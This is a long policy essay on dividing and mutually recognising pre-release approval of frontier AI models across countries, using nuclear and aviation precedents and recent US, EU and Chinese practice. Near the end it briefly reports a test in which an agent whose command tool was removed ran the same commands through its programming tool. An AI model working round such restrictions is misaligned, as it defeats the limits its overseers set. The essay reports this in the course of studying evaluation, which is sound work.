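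A computing threshold for regulation is hard to set because better methods and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of training a model with a given ability. In 2024, *Certified Safe* estimated that training a model with the ability implied by its threshold would cost more than $150 million, and cited a projection that this would fall to $1 million by 2028. If the threshold stayed fixed, better methods would allow dangerous models to be trained with too little computing to reach it, while cheaper chips would bring more developers above it than the regulator could handle. Raising the threshold would reduce the regulator's workload but leave even more of the dangerous models unregulated.

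The last is the burden on American companies, which might lose their lead to foreign rivals while waiting for approval. Sharing findings between countries could reduce that burden, since a company would not have to prove the same thing repeatedly. But this would mainly help companies that sell in many markets, and it would not help against a competitor whose government required no approval.

### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

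*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for articles, preprints and reports in English, screened their titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up their references. Each work had to engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations about AI. Hatz excluded works that only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons.

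That method tends to miss scholars who considered the comparison and dropped it, so the review is a good guide to how researchers use the nuclear comparison, but it can't show how many find it useful.

The 43 works cover the early history of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Researchers find AI most comparable to nuclear technology in the scale of possible harm and in having both civilian and military uses. Many also compare advanced chips to uranium because both are physical, come through a narrow supply chain, and are easier to control than knowledge. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and a trained model can spread without any chips changing hands.

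The comparison is weakest where it depends on inspecting physical objects. Software is easy to copy and changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and governments lack the agreement about the danger that many shared after Hiroshima. Most works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" therefore also stress its limits, and several propose combining parts of different institutions.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because researchers learn from the failure what will not work. That is true, but almost any comparison would be useful by this standard. A government designing an institution needs to know which parts of an existing model to copy, and a poor match does not help it decide.

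In a 2024 study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, Jeffrey Ding found that for complex technologies, sharing required close technical work and a high degree of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI testers would face the same difficulty whenever they could not explain a safeguard without explaining how the model works. Merlin Stein and others suggest that private auditors check a company's management and security under public supervision, while public bodies test models for the most serious dangers. A second country could rely more easily on the public bodies' tests than on the private audits.

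Researchers who draw these lessons have very few cases to work from. Nuclear weapons appeared once, under particular leaders and at the start of a particular rivalry, and there is no way to test how a different plan would have worked in the 1940s.

### One developer for many countries

The boldest idea from nuclear history is to let only one international organisation develop the dangerous technology. The American government's Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an authority that would own the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear plants. Countries could operate safer facilities, such as research reactors, under licence. The United States presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet government saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

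Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) revive the idea for AI under the name "International Monopoly". They compare it with a regime that limits which countries have the technology and another that relies on verification, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis more firmly proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other development and share the benefits. They said they were not addressing whether this was politically possible or what rules would enforce the ban.

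Giving the consortium an exclusive right to develop AI settles who builds the models, but not who does any of the five jobs of approval. For example, it doesn't settle whether France could refuse a model that the consortium had judged safe. A promise to share the benefits doesn't settle this either, because countries may disagree about whether something is a benefit or a danger. The consortium would also have a reason to approve its own work, a conflict of interest like that of Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima.

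The 1946 report offers a better starting point, because it separated dangerous activities from safer ones and proposed letting countries run the safer ones. An AI consortium could keep its models on its own computers and offer each country a limited service, which that country's regulator could accept, restrict or refuse. A separate examiner would still have to test the model first. Staffing the examiner could be harder than it is now, because the consortium, as a monopoly, would employ most of the people who understood the most advanced models. There would also be no rival developer to point out the consortium's mistakes.

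### Agreements between rivals

Other proposals leave AI development to companies and try to get rival governments to restrain them. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. The second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier* (2026), argues that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

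Whether restraint is rational depends on what a country gains by racing alone. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, an all-out race 1, and holding back while the other races 0. If racing alone is worth 4, each country does better by racing no matter what the other does. If the risk of disaster reduces the value of racing alone to 2, each prefers restraint as long as it thinks the chance of the other cheating is below one half. Audits help in the second case because they lower that chance. In the first case, they would only confirm that both countries were racing, unless the agreement also included penalties.

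Some American critics expect China to sign such an agreement and ignore it while American companies obey. Mauricio Baker partly answers this concern in a 2023 study that Hatz reviews. Drawing on nuclear arms control, Baker argues that verification could become manageable if governments focused on things they can check, such as chips, and developed the methods in advance.

An audit of this kind would help examine models and monitor developers. The US government could use it to check whether Chinese companies were keeping to agreed limits, but an agreement between the US and China would not establish whether a model was suitable for hospitals in Kenya.

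*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which any model above a computing threshold would face rigorous oversight, including audits of the model and of the developer's information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. No international body has that power over a nuclear power station. The countries that in 2015 rejected a binding duty to improve old reactors would presumably be wary of a treaty that let foreign officials pause development at their leading AI companies.

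### Objections to a new institution

Testers can't yet write a complete list of requirements for approving AI systems, so an international body founded now might officially endorse weak tests. Trager and colleagues answer that governments can agree on an organisation's structure before its standards. Aviation followed roughly that order. Governments signed the Chicago Convention in 1944, and ICAO adopted its first airworthiness standards in 1949. But the leading aviation countries already had their own codes by 1944, and AI regulators have much less to build on.

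*Certified Safe* suggests starting with broad principles and making them more specific as experience grows. That would avoid making a bad test a lasting part of the rules. It would also make it harder for countries to rely on each other's approvals for some years, because two regulators can apply the same principle and reach different answers, as they do with "reasonably achievable" in radiation protection.

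International agreement is also slow. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) begins by asking whether international law should govern AI at all, which lawyers are still debating. In 2023 Trager and colleagues wanted governments to settle the IAIO's structure within six months of a summit, but more than three years later the organisation does not exist.

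Their fallback was to start with a few countries and expand. A small group could move faster, and aviation shows that two authorities can accomplish much without waiting for everyone else. But the approach becomes harder if the group closes its markets to countries that had no part in writing its rules. The IAEA reserves seats on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the IAIO might do the same for the countries leading in AI. Those countries might not join without that influence, but others could see the arrangement as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

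Companies could also gain too much influence. A handful of them employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models, so any standard-setter would need their help. Two of the twelve people who wrote the IAIO proposal worked for Microsoft, though the proposal calls industry capture "an ever-present concern". It cites the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides votes equally among environmental, social and economic members. Balanced voting would make it harder for companies to write lenient rules, but it would not give regulators the technical experts they need. The FAA had too few engineers who understood the new software on the 737 MAX.

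Fees from developers are one way for a regulator to pay for such engineers. *Certified Safe* notes that fees supplied $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, budgeted for the safety of medical products in 2024. It warns that similar fees for AI could bring the regulator too close to the companies that pay them. A levy that did not depend on the number of approvals would at least remove the incentive to approve more models.

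Some writers on AI institutions confuse nuclear safety with arms control. Trager and colleagues contrast their plan with an AI body modelled on the IAEA, saying that under theirs national regulators, not an international organisation, would deal with companies. This contrast holds for the IAEA's safeguards inspections but not for its work on reactor safety, which already leaves national regulators to deal with companies. Critics also confuse the two when they cite the agency's trouble enforcing rules against weapons as evidence about safety standards, for which its peer reviews would be better evidence.

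Trager and colleagues separate civilian from military AI, arguing that arms control is slower and often fails. The separation makes their plan easier to negotiate, but it is less clear in practice because the same model may help a company find flaws in its own software and help an army attack someone else's.

### The case against approving models

Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell questioned approval regulation for AI in *An FDA for AI?*, a paper for the 2024 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. They did not reject it outright, but they argued that simply copying drug regulation would suit frontier AI badly. A drug is a definite product whose risks researchers can measure in large trials, whereas with AI it may be unclear what the product is, several companies may share responsibility for it, and nobody can put a probability on the worst outcomes.

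*Certified Safe* responds to several of their objections. On measuring risk, it argues that a regulator might not need exact probabilities and could instead require developers to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable. Regulators in other industries, including nuclear power, work this way. AI testers also have one advantage over drug researchers, since they can put millions of questions to a model without endangering a patient, but they can't recruit a representative sample of future attackers.

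Carpenter and Ezell also worried that there might be too many developers to supervise. *Certified Safe* calls this a shallow problem because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. That is true of the most advanced models in any given year, but the proposal's own cost projections imply that more developers will be able to afford older abilities that are still dangerous. A regulator could carefully approve every new frontier model and still miss a smaller model that can help with a cyberattack as well as last year's frontier models could.

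An alternative is to regulate the uses of AI instead of the models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds serious objections to both approaches and notes that rules on uses can be at least as burdensome as rules on models. A hospital, a bank and a school might each have to prove that the same model is safe. Once anyone can download a model, rules on uses also come too late to stop criminals, who will not apply for permission. But these rules let each country decide which uses to allow, a decision that is hard to delegate even to a competent foreign examiner.

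## How governments review AI models now

The US government has agreements to test new models from five American developers before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government has also updated the 2024 agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

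CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model can do without them. The testers can work in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies may join them. CAISI gives developers its findings but has no power to stop a release.

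For a time CAISI also published some of its work, including an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June 2026 administration officials told it to pause public reports, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing and share its results inside the government.

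### The June order

The pause came a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires agencies to develop a classified method for measuring how good a model is at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

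A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end when selected companies get the model, which may be well before the public does. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon does not affect whether it qualifies, although CAISI may test the same model for other dangers.

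An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) thought the delay was worth accepting but questioned whether CAISI had enough staff to do the reviews, since developers had recently released six models in three months. Trump called off the signing of that draft a few hours before the ceremony, after a former adviser passed on the industry's fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing.

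The framework that officials finished in August is unpublished. Its benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the document itself is not, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The companies at an August briefing accepted the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that they could not scan or photograph the document, so they had been working largely from memory. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

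### Two models withdrawn

The government took its strongest action of 2026 without this framework, which was still unwritten. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic was offering Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. It had no quick way to tell which users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone.

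The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity, according to the Harvard Law Review. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department has used such notices fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It is legally unsettled whether a notice can cover a model that stays on the developer's computers, because answering a foreigner's prompt may not count as an export.

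The government did not publish its reasons. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some people blamed Anthropic for giving a South Korean telecommunications company a powerful version without White House permission, but the cause is disputed. Fable 5 returned to the public on 30 June, after 18 days. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials used such a blunt measure because the United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating a model's security risks and no milder remedies for the risks it finds.

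Users abroad lost the models without warning, which angered Europeans, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations. When a home authority suspends a type certificate, other countries still decide whether the aircraft on their own registers can fly, but this order took effect everywhere at once. Foreign regulators could not have kept Fable 5 running even if they considered it safe, and they learned nothing from the order about why it might be dangerous.

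### GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first such request to an American company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

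OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to the partners only. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. On 8 July, after 12 days of limited release, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The government did not publish the tests that led to this approval.

### Voluntary review or a licence

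The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The think tank says OpenAI complied having just seen what happened to Anthropic. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime", so the criticism is not limited to one party.

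The government describes the scheme as voluntary. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A White House official also called the scheme voluntary when the framework was finished, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A source told Axios that officials stepped in on GPT-5.6 because its abilities resembled those of Mythos, and that the administration was not becoming stricter in general.

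The government is right that the review is formally voluntary, since the order sets no penalty for a developer that skips it. But as critics point out, a developer that has watched the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's best models has a strong reason to agree to requests. The critics' evidence is mainly two cases from one month, both before the framework was complete. Neither shows how the government would treat a company that declined a review in December.

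Another country would care less about what the review process is called than about what it produces. An ordinary licensing system has written criteria, and an applicant that fails can learn which one it failed. When the administration cleared GPT-5.6, it indicated only that it no longer objected to the launch. An aviation authority could not validate a foreign design from a statement like that, because it would need to see the certification basis (the standards applied to the design) and a finding that the design met them.

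Companies took on more of the checking on 29 September, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page commitment with Trump, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to monitor their abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent external auditor to check again, and report all this to an independent committee of its board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

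Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing the September commitment, which Trump called "morally binding". Trump also said the models' complexity made it very hard for outsiders to "get into these models". An auditor under the commitment answers to the company, whereas the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX at least did so on behalf of the FAA.

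### Europe's division of labour

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, splits oversight between an EU body and national authorities. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises *general-purpose models*, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. National authorities supervise most *AI systems*, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants.

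The act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties. Developers that sign it send the AI Office a safety report on each such model around the time of release.

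The AI Office does not approve the report, and the developer can launch the model without waiting for a reply. The office's powers apply after launch. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

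At the national level, the EU's AI Act places the heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing. In most of these fields the developer assesses its own system. For some products an independent testing organisation must examine the system, and every member state then accepts that organisation's certificate. This is close to acceptance in aviation, since a German authority does not repeat an examination done in Spain. The act also allows the EU to authorise testing organisations in countries with which it has an agreement.

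Most of this national work has not begun. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside products with their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts, to 2 August 2028. National authorities can already act against practices the act bans, but they and the AI Office have little experience of working together yet.

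The responsibilities of the AI Office and national authorities overlap. If one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can supervise both. The political agreement behind the July amendment confirmed this arrangement but left national authorities in charge in certain fields, including law enforcement, border control and banking. If a national authority cannot investigate a product because its maker won't disclose enough about the underlying model, the authority can ask the AI Office for help. The office must then supply the relevant information within 30 days.

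When a national authority in the EU restricts a dangerous AI system, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the other member states must restrict the system too. This goes further than any procedure between the FAA and EASA, because EU countries have in effect agreed in advance to rely on one another's restrictions. They could agree to this because they share a law and a court that can settle disputes about it, which countries outside the EU do not.

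The AI Office does less than EASA before a product reaches users, but it may do more afterwards, since it can fine developers directly. The EU has shown that countries will let a common body supervise AI models on their behalf, but it has not tested whether they would let that body approve models before release.

### China's filing system

China comes closer than the EU or the United States to issuing a deployment approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file the service with the country's internet regulator. Before accepting a filing, officials can question it and test the service. They publish lists of the services that pass.

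A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets unusually specific criteria. Developers should put at least 1,000 questions to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Political censorship partly determines which answers are acceptable, so another country could not use the overall result. It might use the answers to questions on topics such as weapons, if it could see them separately.

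### Recognition inside the United States

Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois let a developer meet some state duties by complying with a federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

A state agency first decides that a federal law, regulation or guidance document is substantially equivalent to the state's requirements or stricter. The developer then files a declaration that it will follow the federal standard, and the state treats it as compliant for as long as it does. A developer that breaches the federal standard also breaches state law, so the state can still enforce the duty.

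California and New York limit this to reports of critical safety incidents. Illinois also allows it for the safety framework that each large developer must write and for the independent audits that the state will require from 2028. None of these states requires permission to release a model, so the three clauses don't cover it.

The states have had few federal rules to recognise so far, because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law and the White House framework is voluntary. Axios reports that the framework also has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. Under the clauses, states recognise rules rather than findings about a model, so a state official would compare two texts, which is easier than deciding whether to trust someone else's test.

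The states had a particular reason to offer these clauses. Congress can override state laws, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers think the clauses make a court less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly does so. Two independent countries would not face that pressure, but they could still copy the procedure, in which the authority giving up some of its work decides whether the substitute is good enough.

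### Tests by several governments

Britain and the United States examined models together before they had agreed on a procedure for relying on each other's work. In late 2024 their AI institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, in areas such as biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the two published joint reports. Those reports are much more useful to a third country than anything the American government has released about GPT-5.6.

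A wider group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has run three joint exercises. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. They chose a model that anyone can download so that each institute could run the same version without negotiating access.

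In the second exercise, in early 2025, institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, France and elsewhere tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people checked them too. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated grading both varied with the language and the type of harm. A country should therefore be careful about relying on English-language results, even from a very good testing institute.

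The third exercise, in 2025, covered *agents*, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants said they mainly wanted to find problems with the test methods and cared less about how the models scored. The network's participant lists for the second and third exercises do not include the United States, where most of the developers are.

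As in MDEP's reactor reviews, each government made its own decisions, and none has said that it admitted or refused a model because of these exercises. The exercises could still show whether two institutes get the same result from the same test, which is useful to know before one of them stops testing and relies on the other's results.

### Certificates for management

Private certificates already gain acceptance abroad more easily than government findings. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks, what records it keeps and how it corrects mistakes. A private certifier audits the organisation and issues a certificate, which customers in many countries accept. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025.

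An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI work. An auditor can confirm that a developer has a procedure for assessing a new model without judging whether the model is dangerous. European standards bodies chose to draft a separate standard for the quality management that the AI Act requires, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 concentrates on an organisation's own objectives, while the act is meant to protect the public. A regulator could reasonably use the certificate to skip some questions about a developer's record-keeping, but using it as a substitute for testing would be a mistake.

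### Outsiders inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

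OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four "embedded" assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

METR's access goes deeper than a few weeks of testing before a launch. Someone who works inside the company may notice that staff have rushed a test or ignored a warning. Investigators of the 737 MAX found that kind of problem only after two crashes. But unlike bank examiners, whom a bank cannot ask to leave, METR has no legal power and depends on the companies' continued consent. Even a month's delay could also make a report too late for a foreign regulator deciding about a launch.

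### Whether one regulator could rely on another today

| Review | Who examines | Who decides on release | Criteria | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American framework | Government testers, if the developer agrees | The developer, sometimes at the government's request | Classified cyber benchmarks and thresholds | The June order, but not the framework |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The developer, and the AI Office if it chooses | The developer; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model later | The AI Act and a public code | Some developers' summaries |
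| Chinese filing | The developer, then officials | The internet regulator | Public rules and standards | Lists of accepted services |
| Joint exercises | Several government institutes | Nobody | Mostly public tests | Reports on methods and results |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A private certifier | The developer | A published management standard | Usually the certificate |
| Embedded assessors | METR and other private groups | The developer | A scope agreed with each company | Assessors' reports, after redactions |

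If Brazil wanted to allow a new American model based on American tests, its officials would need to know which version the Americans had tested, whether its safeguards were on, which dangers the tests covered, the threshold for each, and the results. Public documents currently provide almost none of this. The June order provides for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention allied governments.

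Brazil might ask to test the model itself, but the rules on that are unclear too. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August story on the framework's contents, reported that outsiders did not know whether a foreign government could be a "trusted partner". In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By then the White House had dropped its September objection to early British testing, so Britain's access depended on a policy that had changed twice within a month.

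Officials have reason to keep some details of AI tests secret. If they published the questions in a cyberattack test, developers could train models to pass it and criminals could learn from it. The case for secrecy is weaker for the list of dangers tested, the number of attempts, or the kind of access testers had. The FAA and EASA publish their procedures for relying on each other's findings while keeping manufacturers' design data confidential, and they spent years learning which findings to trust.

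Some governments could rely on American test results even if the results are classified. Close allies already exchange secret intelligence, and Britain could receive the results in the same way. British officials could then skip some tests, though they would find it hard to explain to a court or to Parliament why they had allowed a model into the country. Brazil and most other countries would not get the results.

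The EU's AI Office can also demand test results directly from a developer that sells in Europe, without the American government's permission. It would probably not get results that the American government had classified. A European decision would then depend mostly on the developer's tests of its own model, unless the AI Office ran its own tests and so did the work that relying on American findings was supposed to avoid.

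## Dividing the approval of one AI model

Suppose companies in Canada, France and Japan jointly own an AI developer that runs its newest model from data centres in Canada. The model writes software, reads documents in dozens of languages and can operate websites for its customers. The developer wants to launch it simultaneously in those three countries and seven others, including Brazil and Kenya. Each of the ten countries has a regulator that can refuse to approve its deployment, and all ten belong to an international body with its own testing staff.

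Governments are some way from this. In Britain, for example, developers submit models for testing voluntarily. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

### Three ways to divide the work

Under an approach modelled on aviation, the international body would test the whole model against common requirements. Each country would also file a short list of differences, the points on which it has extra requirements. Kenya might list fraud in Kiswahili that involves mobile money. Such differences arose in the 2025 joint test of AI agents, for which Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks, some of which mentioned the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa. Singapore's testers replaced M-Pesa with an Indian service in the Hindi version,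 according to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Kenya's regulator would examine the points on its list, rely on the international body's report for everything else and issue its own approval.

If AI approval followed the nuclear pattern, the international body would only publish standards. Kenya's regulator would get access to the AI model, run all the tests and decide for itself. It could read Brazil's report but couldn't simply adopt its conclusion.

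A third pattern combines the two. The international body examines and approves the model, and each national regulator decides who in its country may use it and for what. Brazil might allow it in banks but not in courts. A regulator would not test the model again unless it had reason to doubt the body's findings. The EU's AI Act divides supervision in a similar way, although no EU office approves models before launch.

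### What each pattern would cost

The figures below are assumptions used only to compare the patterns. A full examination takes 400 staff-days, a validation of listed differences takes 60, and a review of one use, such as in hospitals, takes 30. Each country reviews three uses.

| Pattern | Examining the model | Reviewing uses | Total staff-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10 × 400 = 4,000 | 900 | 4,900 |
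| Aviation | 400 + 10 × 60 = 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |
| Combination | 400 | 900 | 1,300 |

The aviation pattern saves work even with two countries, which would need 520 days to examine the model instead of 800. With ten countries, it still saves work if each validation takes less than 360 days, which is nearly as long as a full examination.

The number of specialists may matter more than the number of days. Governments would need 200 specialists at the same time to finish ten full examinations in four working weeks. The aviation pattern would need 50, with 20 at the international body and three in each of the ten countries. Kenya would have to find three specialists instead of 20.

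The combination is cheapest because it drops the ten validations. But then nobody outside the body routinely tests the model, so the body's mistakes are more likely to reach all ten countries.

### The chance that every reviewer misses a hazard

Suppose a user can talk the model into attacking a payment system, and any one reviewer has a 10% chance of missing this. The chance that two reviewers both miss it depends on how closely their mistakes coincide. If each misses it with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, both miss it with probability

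*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

When *r* is 0, the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and the chance that both miss a hazard is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. It rises to 5.5% when *r* is 0.5. When *r* is 1, it rises to 10% because both reviewers miss the same hazards, so the second adds nothing.

A correlation of 0.5 would arise if both reviewers relied on the same test and got the same answer half the time, and worked independently the other half. Adding more such reviewers barely helps. If ten regulators all rely on one test half the time, the chance that all ten miss the hazard is still about 5%.

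Shared tests raise *r* because they give every reviewer the same gaps. If the test has no question about payment systems, none of the reviewers will ask one. A shared grader has the same effect. In the fraud and data-leak part of the 2025 exercise, the better of two AI graders disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and both AI graders were usually too lenient. Institutes that all relied on the same lenient grader would tend to pass the same unsafe answers.

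Joint exercises can also look more independent than they are. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of the three international joint tests and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote tasks, translated and graded, but the records don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. A report with nine governments' names on it may therefore rest on far fewer independent sets of results.

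Shared tests are still worth having if they are better than what most countries could write alone. Suppose separate tests would each miss the hazard 20% of the time and a good shared test would miss it 10% of the time. Two independent reviews using separate tests would both miss it 4% of the time. Two reviews using the shared test would both miss it less often than that if *r* were below one third.

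The formula assumes that both reviewers look for the hazard, but in the aviation pattern this is often untrue. If the national lists cover only a third of the serious hazards, the chance that the body and a given regulator both miss one is 7%, even when *r* is 0. MCAS, the software that caused both 737 MAX crashes, was the kind of feature such a list leaves out.

For hazards that cross borders, ten full national reviews can be less safe than one review by a single examiner. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, a single examiner would approve it 10% of the time. If ten regulators each decide for their own country and their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 65% chance that at least one approves it. Criminals in that country could then use the model to attack the other nine.

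Letting any regulator block the model everywhere would solve this problem, but it would also block many safe models. If ten regulators each wrongly rejected 5% of safe models, and their errors were independent, together they would block about 40% of safe models. One regulator's refusal should therefore lead the others to re-examine the model, but it should not automatically bind them.

Each of the ten regulators could also spend 15 days on a test of its own design, which the international body would not see beforehand. These tests would add only 150 staff-days to the combination and would be less likely to all miss the same problem.

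### Whether the approved model stays the same

An approval can transfer only if the product in Kenya is the one the body tested, and AI products change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by 22 September the company had added two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and corrected some health-test scores after finding a misconfiguration. A week later it added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A regulator that had approved Astra as a chatbot would have had to decide within a month whether the approval also covered these agents.

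The same model can also be sold as different products. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has added filters (*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*). An approval must therefore specify the filters, tools and permitted users as well as the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training.

Even with all of these fixed, a model's abilities can vary. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that reasoning models reliably do better on many tasks when they have more computing time to think. Restricting a model's tools can also limit it less than a regulator expects. When testers in the 2025 exercise took away an agent's tool for typing system commands, it often ran the same commands through its programming tool.

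These facts make it unrealistic to approve an AI model once and treat it as finished. Aviation deals with changing designs by sorting changes into classes, and the ten countries could do the same:

| Change to the model or product | Who acts |
|---|---|
| Corrections that leave abilities and safeguards alone | The developer records them, and the body audits a sample |
| A new use in one country, such as schools | That country's regulator |
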